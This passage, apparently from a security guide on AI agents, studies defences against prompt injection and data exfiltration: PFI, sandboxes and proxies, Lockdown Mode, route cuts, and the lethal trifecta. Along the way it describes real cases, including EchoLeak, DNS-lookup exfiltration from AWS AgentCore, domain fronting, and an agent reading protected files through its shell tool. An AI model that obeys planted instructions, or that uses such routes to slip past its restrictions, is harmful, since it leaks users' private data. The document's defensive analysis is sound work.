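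PFI treats everything the untrusted agent wrote as possibly influenced by everything it read, without checking whether an article had a harmful influence on the summary. This is a stricter substitute of the sort Schneider described, and it will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on extended versions of AgentDojo and of AgentBench OS, a set of tasks that use shell commands. Besides planted instructions, they added attacks that supply false information or dangerous links without telling the agent to do anything. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

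| | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, PFI | AgentBench OS, no defence | AgentBench OS, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which any attack succeeded | 81.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 12.4% | 61.9% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Alerts per task | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.05 |

The zeros depend on Kim and colleagues counting an attack as stopped whenever PFI showed an alert, because the user might then refuse. A user who approves everything would let some of those attacks through. An accountant who gave her assistant 40 tasks a day would see about 60 alerts at the AgentDojo rate and might well stop reading them. An agent that asked the user to approve every call would produce nearly three times as many.

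Agents also finished fewer tasks with PFI. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed 81.4% of the AgentDojo tasks. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that agents failed because of PFI and found that in more than half, the model had used the labels incorrectly. They tested models from 2024, so current ones may do better. On AgentDojo, PFI took about 63% longer per task and used nearly twice as much text.

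PFI prevents a stranger's text from quietly controlling the accountant's email tool, but it is less suited to her main requirement, which is to keep private files from going out. If she puts her invoice folder on the trusted list, the trusted agent can email an invoice to the wrong client by mistake, and PFI will raise no alert.

### Who writes the policy

Someone still has to decide which sources PFI trusts and which tools it treats as sensitive. Kim and colleagues wrote these policies by hand for their tests. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why writing policies is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs, and other people can check that list against the code. An agent's policy may have to be based only on the user's request, which is often vague.

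It is harder to write a safe policy for a second request, because the agent may have read text from strangers while working on the first. If the agent keeps that text, an attacker may be able to influence the new policy. Erasing everything the agent has read avoids this, but also removes useful information.

Each person who could write a policy has only part of the knowledge required. An administrator knows the firm's confidentiality rules but not what the accountant will ask for tomorrow. A tool's developer knows what the tool can do but not which client should receive which invoice. The accountant knows the task and the client, but she probably can't write rules about tool arguments, and she has other work to do.

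In practice, users write much of the policy by answering approval prompts while they are trying to finish something else. PFI lets a user trust a source once, always or never. Claude Code offers to save an allow rule so that the user doesn't see the same prompt again, but only if the prompt can show everything the rule would permit. When a user approves several joined commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, so she doesn't approve more than she saw.

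Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that apply to every task, and the policies that the language model writes can't permit anything those rules forbid. The accountant's administrator could forbid attachments to any address that isn't on the client list, and the model could then narrow the allowed addresses to one client's for each task. To stop the assistant sending one client's invoice to another, the administrator would also need a list linking each client's folder to the right addresses, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

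A rule that is correct for each call may still permit too much over time. Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation, the combined effect of many permitted actions, as one of the two main gaps in current systems for authorizing agents. The accountant might let her assistant answer a supplier's question about one payment, but 50 such answers could reveal most of a client's ledger. A rule engine can stop the assistant after ten emails, but the number of emails is only a rough guide to how much they reveal.

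## What does blocking the network guarantee?

An administrator who mainly wants to control where the accountant's files can go can leave all of her assistant's tools in place and stop the programs behind them from reaching other computers. A private file then can't reach an outsider over the network, no matter what instruction led a program to open it. But a total block would also stop the assistant from emailing summaries to clients, so most network blocks have exceptions.

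A network block guarantees that a confined program can't connect directly to any destination that isn't permitted, as long as the operating system and the block work as designed. It doesn't control what a permitted destination does with the data it receives, and it doesn't apply to programs that run outside it.

### How the block works

Claude Code's sandbox is a well-documented example. According to Anthropic, a command that the model runs in the sandbox reaches the network like this:

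1. Claude Code starts the command as a process inside the sandbox. Any process that the command starts is inside the sandbox too.
2. The operating system gives these processes no direct route to the network. On Linux they run in a separate network namespace, a private set of connections that isn't joined to the computer's own. On a Mac, a built-in system called Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to a proxy.
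3. The proxy is a program on the same computer that runs outside the sandbox and provides the only way out. Claude Code sets variables that direct other programs to it.
4. The proxy compares the name of the requested host, such as github.com, with lists of allowed and denied domains.
5. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up the host's numerical address. It refuses if the name leads only to the user's own computer or to certain other local addresses, and otherwise relays the traffic.

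A program that ignores the variables fails to connect, because the proxy is its only route to the network. Most database programs fail in the sandbox for this reason, even when the user has allowed the host they connect to.

Unlike a deny rule in the harness, a network block doesn't depend on how the model words a command, because the operating system enforces it when a running process tries to connect. The same restriction applies to a plainly worded command, a script the model wrote earlier and a program hidden in a downloaded package.

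For processes inside the sandbox, this nearly meets Anderson's requirement that a check always operate. But Anthropic notes that sandboxed processes share the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could in theory let one escape. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, provides stronger separation.

The proxy is only as strict as its handling of hosts that aren't on either list. Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty, and in ordinary use the program asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts by default. An administrator who wants a fixed list has to turn on a setting that blocks every other host in all modes.

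### Why the block also needs file isolation

A command that can't reach the network may still be able to change files. If it alters a program that later runs outside the sandbox, or that program's settings file, the program could make the connection instead. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, therefore describes file and network limits as equally necessary.

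By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the user's working folder, any folders the user has added, and a temporary folder. Even there, the operating system blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files. A user can turn off the file limits and keep the network block, but Anthropic warns that a command could then widen its own access the next time it runs. A project's settings can't turn off the limits, so opening a downloaded project doesn't remove them.

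The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and tokens. Every command could read the accountant's private files, and only the network block would keep them from an outsider. Her administrator could also deny commands access to particular folders. That would protect those folders even if a permitted site leaked data, because commands couldn't read the files in them.

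Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so a program that leaked the placeholder would give an outsider nothing useful.

### Which tools the sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not all of the model's other tools.

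| Part of Claude Code | Does the sandbox limit it? |
|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes |
| Built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files | No, they follow permission rules |
| Built-in tools for fetching and searching the web | No, they follow permission rules |
| MCP servers and hooks on the same computer | No, they run with the user's full access |
| Control of the screen, mouse and keyboard | No, it acts on the user's real desktop |

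The list of allowed domains has no effect on the built-in web-fetching tool. If the administrator allowed commands to reach only one website, the model could still use that tool to request a page from another, unless a permission rule prevented it. An email tool supplied by an MCP server on her computer would also run outside the sandbox.

Commands can run outside Claude Code's sandbox. The user can exempt particular programs, and the model may ask to retry a blocked command without the sandbox unless an administrator has turned that option off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. On Windows, the sandbox is available only inside the Linux environment that Windows can host.

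A user can cover the other tools by running the whole Claude Code program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which the built-in sandbox is based on. She then has to allow connections to the model's provider, because Claude Code can't work without the model. Anthropic points out that the user's prompts and the files Claude Code reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox. If the provider counts as an outsider under the accountant's duty of confidentiality, none of these sandboxes will satisfy that duty.

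When Anthropic announced the sandbox, it said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" and couldn't affect the user's overall security. Anthropic now says in its documentation that the sandbox reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary". The documentation is the better guide because it lists specific ways data can still get out.

The sandbox can still make users safer by reducing permission prompts, which it cut by 84% in Anthropic's own use. A user who sees fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but she also relies more on the block.

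### Host names and encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can't read the contents. Claude Code's proxy normally decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name the program supplies. It can't distinguish a download from an upload to the same site, or one customer's account from another's. If the administrator permits commands to reach the accountant's mail provider, the proxy will relay a message to a stranger just as it would one to the right client.

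The supplied name can also be misleading. Large hosting companies serve many websites from shared machines, which can make it possible to reach one site under the name of another, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use this technique to reach a host that isn't on the list.

Some proxies can decrypt traffic before passing it on. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a proxy with a "limited" mode that permits only the types of web request meant for reading. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), an independent guide, explains that the proxy can't see the type of an encrypted request unless decryption is turned on. With decryption off, "limited" mode therefore restricts much less than its name suggests. Even with decryption on, a request meant for reading can carry data out in the address it asks for.

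Decrypting traffic has drawbacks. The proxy must present its own certificate in place of the website's, and programs that don't accept it won't connect. The proxy also handles private messages and passwords in readable form, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers. Reading the traffic is useful only if someone has written rules about its contents. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to fill in hidden credentials, but it doesn't add content filtering.

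A proxy built for one service can enforce a much more precise rule. In the web version of Claude Code, a special proxy handles all communication with Git, the system programmers use to store and share versions of their code. It checks, for example, that the session sends changes only to the branch the user chose. It then adds the real GitHub token, which never enters the sandbox. According to Anthropic, this protects the user even if an attacker controls the code in the sandbox. The accountant could use a similar proxy to check each email recipient, but someone would have to build it for her mail provider.

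### When an empty list allowed everything

An allowlist with no entries should block every destination. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, reports that Anthropic's sandbox runtime failed to enforce its network block properly if the policy contained no allowed domains, so programs could make requests outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16.

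The fault affected the users who wanted the strictest policy. Someone who permitted one website should have had a working block, but someone who permitted none might have had no effective block. Developers can easily make this kind of mistake because software often treats an empty setting as one that nobody has filled in.

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of only 1.8 out of 10. That score describes the flaw in general, not its importance to a particular user. For someone running untrusted code beside private files with no other protection, the network block could be the most important control on the computer. A user could have found the problem by trying to reach an ordinary website from inside the sandbox, but not by reading the settings, because the list was empty as intended.

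### Permitted sites that pass data on

Even when a block works correctly, a permitted site may give the data to somebody else. Let D be the set of permitted destinations and R(D) the set of people who can obtain data once it has reached one of them. The proxy enforces D. If O is the set of outsiders, the accountant needs

R(D) ∩ O = ∅

She can read D in the settings, but to work out R(D) she would have to understand how every permitted service stores, shares and forwards data. GitHub is a difficult case because programmers need it for downloads, but it also accepts uploads and anyone can open an account. Anthropic cites it as an example of a broad domain that can allow data exfiltration.

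EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how a trusted site can become such a path. Copilot could read an employee's email and files but couldn't send email by itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider could still obtain private data by sending the employee one email with instructions planted in it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, those instructions could influence the answer and cause data to leak without the employee clicking anything.

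Microsoft had several defences in place, including a classifier for planted instructions and a filter for outside links. The last was a content security policy, which tells a browser which sites a page may load material from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would retrieve material from other addresses. The browser contacted only a permitted site, as the policy required, and the Teams service passed the request on to the attacker.

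The security company Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a working AI product, but the known thefts were researchers' demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter content policy and a firmer separation between outside email and internal documents. That separation would reduce the chance that a planted instruction reaches private data, so security would depend less on the list of permitted sites.

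### Name lookups

Looking up a website's address can send a little information to an outsider, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. Before a program connects to a website, it usually has to turn the site's name into a numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), a worldwide directory divided among many computers. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the answer, the question can travel on to a server run by the domain's owner, who then sees the name the program asked about.

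AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs code that AI agents write, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Its Sandbox mode was supposed to keep that code off the public internet. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, says AWS had advertised the mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". Its researchers found that lookups of public domain names still left the sandbox. In a demonstration, they used these lookups to send instructions in and get stored files out.

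AWS had left DNS lookups working because the sandboxed code needed them to reach Amazon's storage service. The exception was meant for that one destination, but it let the code look up any name on the internet.

The possible damage also depended on what the code could read. Each interpreter has the permissions of an AWS account role, and BeyondTrust found that a default role from AWS's starter kit let code read all the customer's files in that storage service and all the passwords and keys in another service. A narrower role would have limited the damage without any change to the network.

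BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided to change the documentation instead. It blocked this use of lookups in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Articles from March that say AWS had not issued a patch, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, are therefore out of date on that point. AWS now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access" to its own services.

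The mode had blocked ordinary connections but not the lookups that precede them. A better perimeter covers both, and AWS was eventually able to close the route. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that the case showed perimeter controls are inadequate for AI agents that run code, but that goes further than the evidence supports.

Claude Code's sandbox instead returns an error when a program tries to look up a domain name itself, and the proxy looks up a name only after approving it. A program therefore can't use a lookup to contact the owner of a domain that the proxy would refuse.

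### Programs outside the sandbox

A confined program may be able to send a request to an unconfined program on the same computer, which then acts for it. The network block is still working, because the confined program never connects to the outside itself. Like Bob in Miller's example, the confined program has authority without permission.

Docker is a common example. It runs other programs in isolated containers, and its main program usually has extensive rights over the computer. Other programs send it instructions through a local connection point called a socket. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands use this socket effectively gives them access to the whole computer. The user may think they are only allowing one convenient tool, especially since the list of allowed websites doesn't change.

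Other local connections create similar risks. On a Mac, a user can let sandboxed commands connect to services on her own computer, such as a test version of a website. Anthropic cautions that any of these services that doesn't require a login could then act for the command outside the sandbox. In the Linux environment on a Windows computer, a command may be able to make Windows start a program. Claude Code can block this only if the user has installed an optional filter.

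These are warnings from Anthropic's documentation, not reports of attacks. EchoLeak is a documented case with the same structure on a larger scale. The Teams service ran outside the browser's restrictions and made a request the browser was not allowed to make.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants the program to use the data without passing it to anyone. Blocking the program's messages to its author isn't enough, because the program may have other ways to communicate.

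Lampson divided the ways a program can leak data into three groups. A program can use storage, for instance by leaving data in a file that its author can read later. It can use a legitimate channel, for instance by varying the bill for its work according to the data. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody designed for communication. His example was a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. Another program on the same machine could detect the slowdowns and decode them using a code arranged in advance.

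A program that can't call any other program is easier to confine, but also less useful. Lampson therefore proposed that a confined program may call another program only if the second one is also confined or is trustworthy. Docker and the Teams service fail this test because they are not confined and can't be trusted to keep the caller's data private. Lampson also wanted the customer, not the program, to determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, a fixed price would prevent the program from hiding information in a bill.

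Covert channels are usually slow, so large secrets take a long time to leak. If a channel carries c bits per second, a secret of n bits takes n/c seconds. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes to leak, while a one-megabyte file would take about 93 days. Slowing a channel can therefore protect large files without protecting a password.

The attacker also needs someone or something that can observe the signal, so on an accountant's office computer, covert channels are a less likely route than a permitted website or an overlooked service. Covert channels matter more on cloud computers that run different customers' programs side by side.

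The accountant is more likely to have trouble with Lampson's legitimate channels. Her assistant has to produce summaries for clients, and a planted instruction could alter one. A network block can't distinguish an altered summary from a good one, because both go where she intended.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode applies network blocking to a consumer product, ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 for the enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans. On 4 June it began extending it to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves. The mode is optional. OpenAI originally designed it for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations, and *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says most users don't need it.

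OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the requests that could carry private data to an attacker after the model has followed a planted instruction. It isn't meant to detect those instructions. *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, lists the changes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | No live pages | Cached pages, which may be old or incomplete |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web | Uploading images and generating new ones |
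| Deep research, which prepares long reports from many sources | Off | Ordinary chat and cached browsing |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off | Ordinary chat |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let generated code use the network | Canvas without network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Files that the user uploads |

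With cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of a page that OpenAI already holds, so no request leaves OpenAI's network. A live request would reveal the requested address to the website's owner, and an attacker could arrange for that address to contain private data. The restriction on images closes a similar route, because displaying an image from another site normally requires a request to that site. EchoLeak used automatic image loading to send out private data.

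Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads, the user's ability to share a conversation, or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex. A programmer who gives Codex internet access has to limit that access with Codex's own settings, which include a list of allowed domains and a choice of request types.

#### Apps in personal and managed accounts

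ChatGPT can connect to apps, which are outside services such as email and file storage. On personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services and changes to them where these conflict with its protections. Some features, including the one for personal finances, are unavailable altogether.

In a workspace that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, because users' work may depend on some of them. An administrator chooses which apps people in Lockdown Mode can use and which actions each app can perform, so two people with the mode on could have very different protection.

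OpenAI advises administrators to judge each action by who might see its effects. It recommends against using any untrusted app, and against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky because it makes no visible change, but the app can still supply the private data that another tool leaks. By these standards, writing to the document the accountant shares with clients would be a poor choice, even if she trusted the company that hosts it.

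A user with a personal account can turn off Lockdown Mode for one chat from a label beside the message box, and her other chats stay protected. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns the mode through a user's role. Its restrictions apply even to features that another role grants her, until a workspace owner removes her from the Lockdown Mode role.

#### How a deterministic control can still leave a risk

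OpenAI's announcement says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. OpenAI's help page says that the mode isn't guaranteed to prevent data exfiltration. These statements are compatible because disabling certain tools is different from preventing all exfiltration.

"Deterministically" describes how the control works on the tools it covers. When agent mode is off, ordinary software keeps it off every time, and no wording in a planted instruction can change that. A classifier that blocked 99% of dangerous requests to agent mode would not be deterministic.

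The help page's warning is about an effect that any tool might produce. Lockdown Mode stops an attacker from using agent mode, but the attacker might use an app that the administrator has left on. OpenAI also mentions undiscovered techniques and unexpected combinations of features. In Miller's terms, Lockdown Mode reliably removes some permissions, while the remaining risk depends on the authority that the other permissions provide.

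For a personal account, Lockdown Mode probably removes most of the obvious routes for data to leave, since it restricts both live browsing and apps. For a managed account, the protection depends much more on which apps the administrator allows. A single app that can publish text where strangers can read it could undo much of that protection, even if every tool OpenAI disabled stays disabled.

### What happens behind a working block

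A network block acts on outgoing data, so it does not stop a planted instruction from reaching the model. OpenAI notes that such an instruction could arrive in a cached web page or an uploaded file. The model might then give the user a wrong answer without making any forbidden request. Even without a planted instruction, a block can make answers worse, because the model may have to rely on an old copy of a page.

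Blocking the network does not protect files that the assistant is allowed to change. Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify a project's code if the sandbox lets it write there. Even without a network connection, it could delete work or introduce an error, either by mistake or because an attacker had told it to.

Local damage can also spread beyond the computer later, when the user sends out an altered file. Suppose a planted instruction makes the accountant's assistant change the bank details on an invoice. The sandbox permits the edit because the invoice is in her working folder, and no private file goes to an outsider. That evening, the accountant emails the invoice to the client from her ordinary mail program. That program isn't in the sandbox, so the network block doesn't stop the message.

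## How can a disabled capability return through the tools that remain?

Each control described so far closes only some of the ways a private file can leave the accountant's office. To see whether a combination of controls closes them all, the accountant can draw a graph, which is a set of points with an arrow from one point to another wherever information can pass that way. The private file is the source, where the information starts, and an outsider is the sink, where it must not arrive.

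### Counting the routes

The assistant can get the file's contents with the file-reading tool or with a command that opens the file. From there, four routes lead to an outsider:

1. The assistant emails the contents.
2. It fetches a web address that contains them, and the website's owner sees the address.
3. It runs a command that sends them to another computer.
4. It copies them into the document that clients can read.

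The table shows how many routes stay open under different controls, assuming that each control works as designed.

| Controls in place | Routes left | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the email button | 4 | All |
| Tell the model never to send private files | 4 | All, though the model should use them less often |
| Remove the email tool from the harness | 3 | Web address, command, document |
| Confine commands so that they can't reach the network | 3 | Email, web address, document |
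| Remove the email tool and confine commands | 2 | Web address, document |
| Do both and remove the web-fetching tool | 1 | Document |
| Do all three and stop outsiders from opening the document | 0 | None |
| Remove only the file-reading tool | 4 | All, because a command can still open the file |
| Keep the file where the assistant can't open it | 0 | None |

A stranger who plants instructions needs only one open route.

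The general rule is that an effect is off only when the controls block every route from source to sink. If P is the set of all routes, each made up of steps, and K is the set of steps that the controls block, this means

p ∩ K ≠ ∅ for every route p in P

Mathematicians call a set K that meets this condition a cut. The accountant has at least three cuts to choose from:

- She can close all four ways out, which takes four controls.
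- She can stop both the file-reading tool and commands from opening the file, which takes two.
- She can keep the file on a computer or in an account that the assistant can't use, which takes one.

The third cut is the smallest and the easiest to check, because she doesn't have to know every route out. The first protects only against the routes she has listed. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through the display of Copilot's answer, which isn't one of the four routes above.

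Withholding the file also limits the assistant's usefulness the most, since it can't summarise an invoice it can't read. She could instead give it only the invoice it needs for the current task. Any open route could then expose that invoice, but not the rest of her clients' files.

### The confused deputy

A disabled capability can also return through a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

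Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. One user named the billing file to receive his debugging output. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

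Hardy considered and rejected several checks that the compiler might have made on the file name. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other folders, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse only the billing file, because the folder held other sensitive files and might later hold more. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

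Hardy thought the real problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between them, but some programs needed more than two sources, and the same problem arose with things other than files.

Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities in the narrow sense, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. Instead of typing a file name, the user hands the compiler a ticket that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A user with no ticket for the billing file can't direct output there, and the compiler doesn't have to check any names.

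Tickets would help the accountant less than they helped Tymshare. If the email tool could attach only a file she had handed it, a stranger's text could not make it attach a different one. But the compiler always used each ticket for its intended purpose, whereas a model's actions depend partly on the text it reads. A planted instruction could still lead the model to send the file to the wrong person if it held tickets for both the file and that person.

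#### Stored credentials

Until someone revokes the token for the accountant's mail account, a command that can read the token and reach the mail provider can send email without the email tool. The provider then acts on behalf of whoever wrote the command.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential alone doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. If the mail provider offers tokens with narrower rights, the accountant could give the assistant one that can read messages but not send them. The limit would apply to every program that used the token.

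#### Connected services

A connected service can restore a disabled capability through a side effect. Many online calendars email an invitation to each guest, so an assistant that can create events and add guests can trigger an email even though it has no email tool. Network blocking doesn't prevent this if it allows the calendar site.

The accountant could miss this if she read only the names of her tools. She would have to check what each service does for other people when the assistant changes something in it.

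#### Subagents

Some assistants hand parts of a task to other agents, known as subagents. Surapani and colleagues note that subagents may have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials. If an administrator removes the email tool from the main assistant but leaves it with a subagent, the main assistant can still send email through the subagent.

The usual remedy is to let delegation only narrow rights. If A(x) is the set of actions open to agent x, every subagent should satisfy

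A(subagent) ⊆ A(assistant)

This prevents a subagent from restoring a tool that the main assistant has lost, but either agent can still misuse a tool that both have. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. An inbox belongs in both, because an agent needs authority to read it and its messages may contain a stranger's instructions.

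A check against the first graph might show that the assistant is allowed to email a client, and a check against the second might show that the idea of sending this email came from an attachment. Only a check against both graphs can detect that the assistant is about to use the accountant's authority on a stranger's behalf.

### Can a program find every route?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no procedure can determine, for every system of permissions, whether a right could ever come back.

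The model is a table with a row for each subject, usually a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. One might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it, while others can create or delete subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a particular subject a particular right.

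In the proof, such commands make the table simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Harrison and colleagues arranged the commands so that a right leaks exactly when the simulated machine reaches a certain state. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can answer the safety question for every system of permissions.

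Comparing permissions before and after an event can't rule out temporary access in between. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a program gains the right to read a file through another program and gives it up within the same command. The permissions table ends up unchanged, although the first program briefly had access.

#### What the theorem leaves possible

Harrison and colleagues limited their claim, comparing it with the fact that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary formal grammar is ambiguous. People can still write down the grammar of a particular programming language and prove that it is unambiguous. Similarly, someone may be able to prove that one system is safe, or find a method that works for a whole class of systems.

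They gave such a method for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, but admitted that these systems are "not terribly realistic". According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system that same year in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

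A system that can't create anything new is also open to exhaustive checking, at least in principle. With s subjects, o objects and r kinds of right, its table has at most

2^(s × o × r)

possible states. For three programs, four files and two rights, that is 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which an ordinary computer can go through quickly. The number grows too fast for this to work on a large system.

The theorem therefore doesn't prevent the accountant from checking her own assistant. The assistant has five tools, and she can list what each one reads and where it sends information. The tool that runs commands is the hardest to check, because a command can create files, install programs and start other processes. If she can't confine it, she should assume that it can do anything her user account can do, which is cautious but keeps the list short. She has to repeat the check whenever someone connects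 a new service.

Even a complete answer to the safety question would not fully answer hers, because Harrison and colleagues asked whether a program could obtain a right, and she wants to prevent an effect. In Miller's example, Bob's text ends up in the user file even though he never gets the right to write to it.

### Willison's lethal trifecta

Most people who connect tools to an assistant will not draw a graph, so two rules of thumb have become popular. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three properties in one system:

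- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that if a system has all three properties, a stranger can use text to instruct the model to fetch private data and send it to him. Removing any one of the properties stops this attack.

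Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect planted instructions, and regards a 95% detection rate as a failing grade. He also points out that vendors usually fix a reported leak by blocking the route the data took out, but they can't do this for combinations of tools that users put together themselves. MCP makes such combinations easy to create, and a single connection can be enough. GitHub's MCP server had all three properties by itself, because it could read public reports written by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

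Removing either of two properties corresponds to a cut in the accountant's graph. Removing access to private data means withholding the file, and removing external communication means closing all four ways out. But removing untrusted content leaves every route open and only stops a stranger from steering the assistant along one. The assistant could still email an invoice to the wrong client by mistake.

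#### How hard it is to remove the way out

Willison thinks the way out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, since an assistant without private data or outside content is much less useful. He approved of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which targets the way out. But he also calls the ways out "almost limitless", and his later notes, in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, include several products that closed one route and left another:

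- Google's coding tool Antigravity kept its model's file tools away from certain files, but in a demonstration published in November 2025 the model read one of them with the tool that runs commands.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and opening one of those messages could load an outside image and leak data in the process.
- The agent in Notion, a program for notes and documents, had a web search tool that also accepted web addresses, so a researcher could use a search to get client data out.
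- Claude's web-fetching tool could open only certain addresses, but these included links on pages it had already fetched, and a researcher showed that its choice of links could reveal the user's name, home city and employer.

In the last case, Anthropic had stopped the model from writing an address that contained private data, but the order in which the model visited permitted addresses could also carry information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

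Willison suggests that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. This would limit the damage if the agent could still reach a disabled capability through another tool and the credentials were stolen.

#### Whether better models make the rule unnecessary

The lethal trifecta would matter less if models reliably ignored planted instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the software decides whether to block an action instead of asking the user each time. An outside company made 720 attempts across 72 attack scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models.

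This result is much better than the competition figures from earlier models. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n bound would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% for attacks of the same kind. But they came from only 72 scenarios, so they were probably less varied than the total suggests.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He was particularly concerned about a malicious package that looks like a normal part of setting up a project, since users want agents to install packages. After reading the results, he still planned to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

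### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker might instead want the assistant to delete a file or change a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
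- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a booking. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's and partly on an older rule for web browsers. According to Kim and colleagues, the browser rule is that a component should never combine untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege.

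Meta reasons that a serious attack has to use all three properties in order. A planted instruction enters through A, reaches something valuable through B and does its damage through C, so removing any one of them stops the attack. The rule gives the accountant three designs for her assistant.

| Property removed | What she would change | What she would lose or still risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only text from sources she trusts | It can't open a new client's attachment, and a trusted client might forward a stranger's text |
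| B | The assistant has no access to client files or other sensitive systems | It can't summarise invoices |
| C | Messages and changes need her approval, or messages go only to trusted recipients | She may approve without reading, and one trusted client might receive another's invoice |

The assistant can also change from one design to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. That access is safe only after communication is removed, because the agent may have read a planted instruction on the web that would still be in its context.

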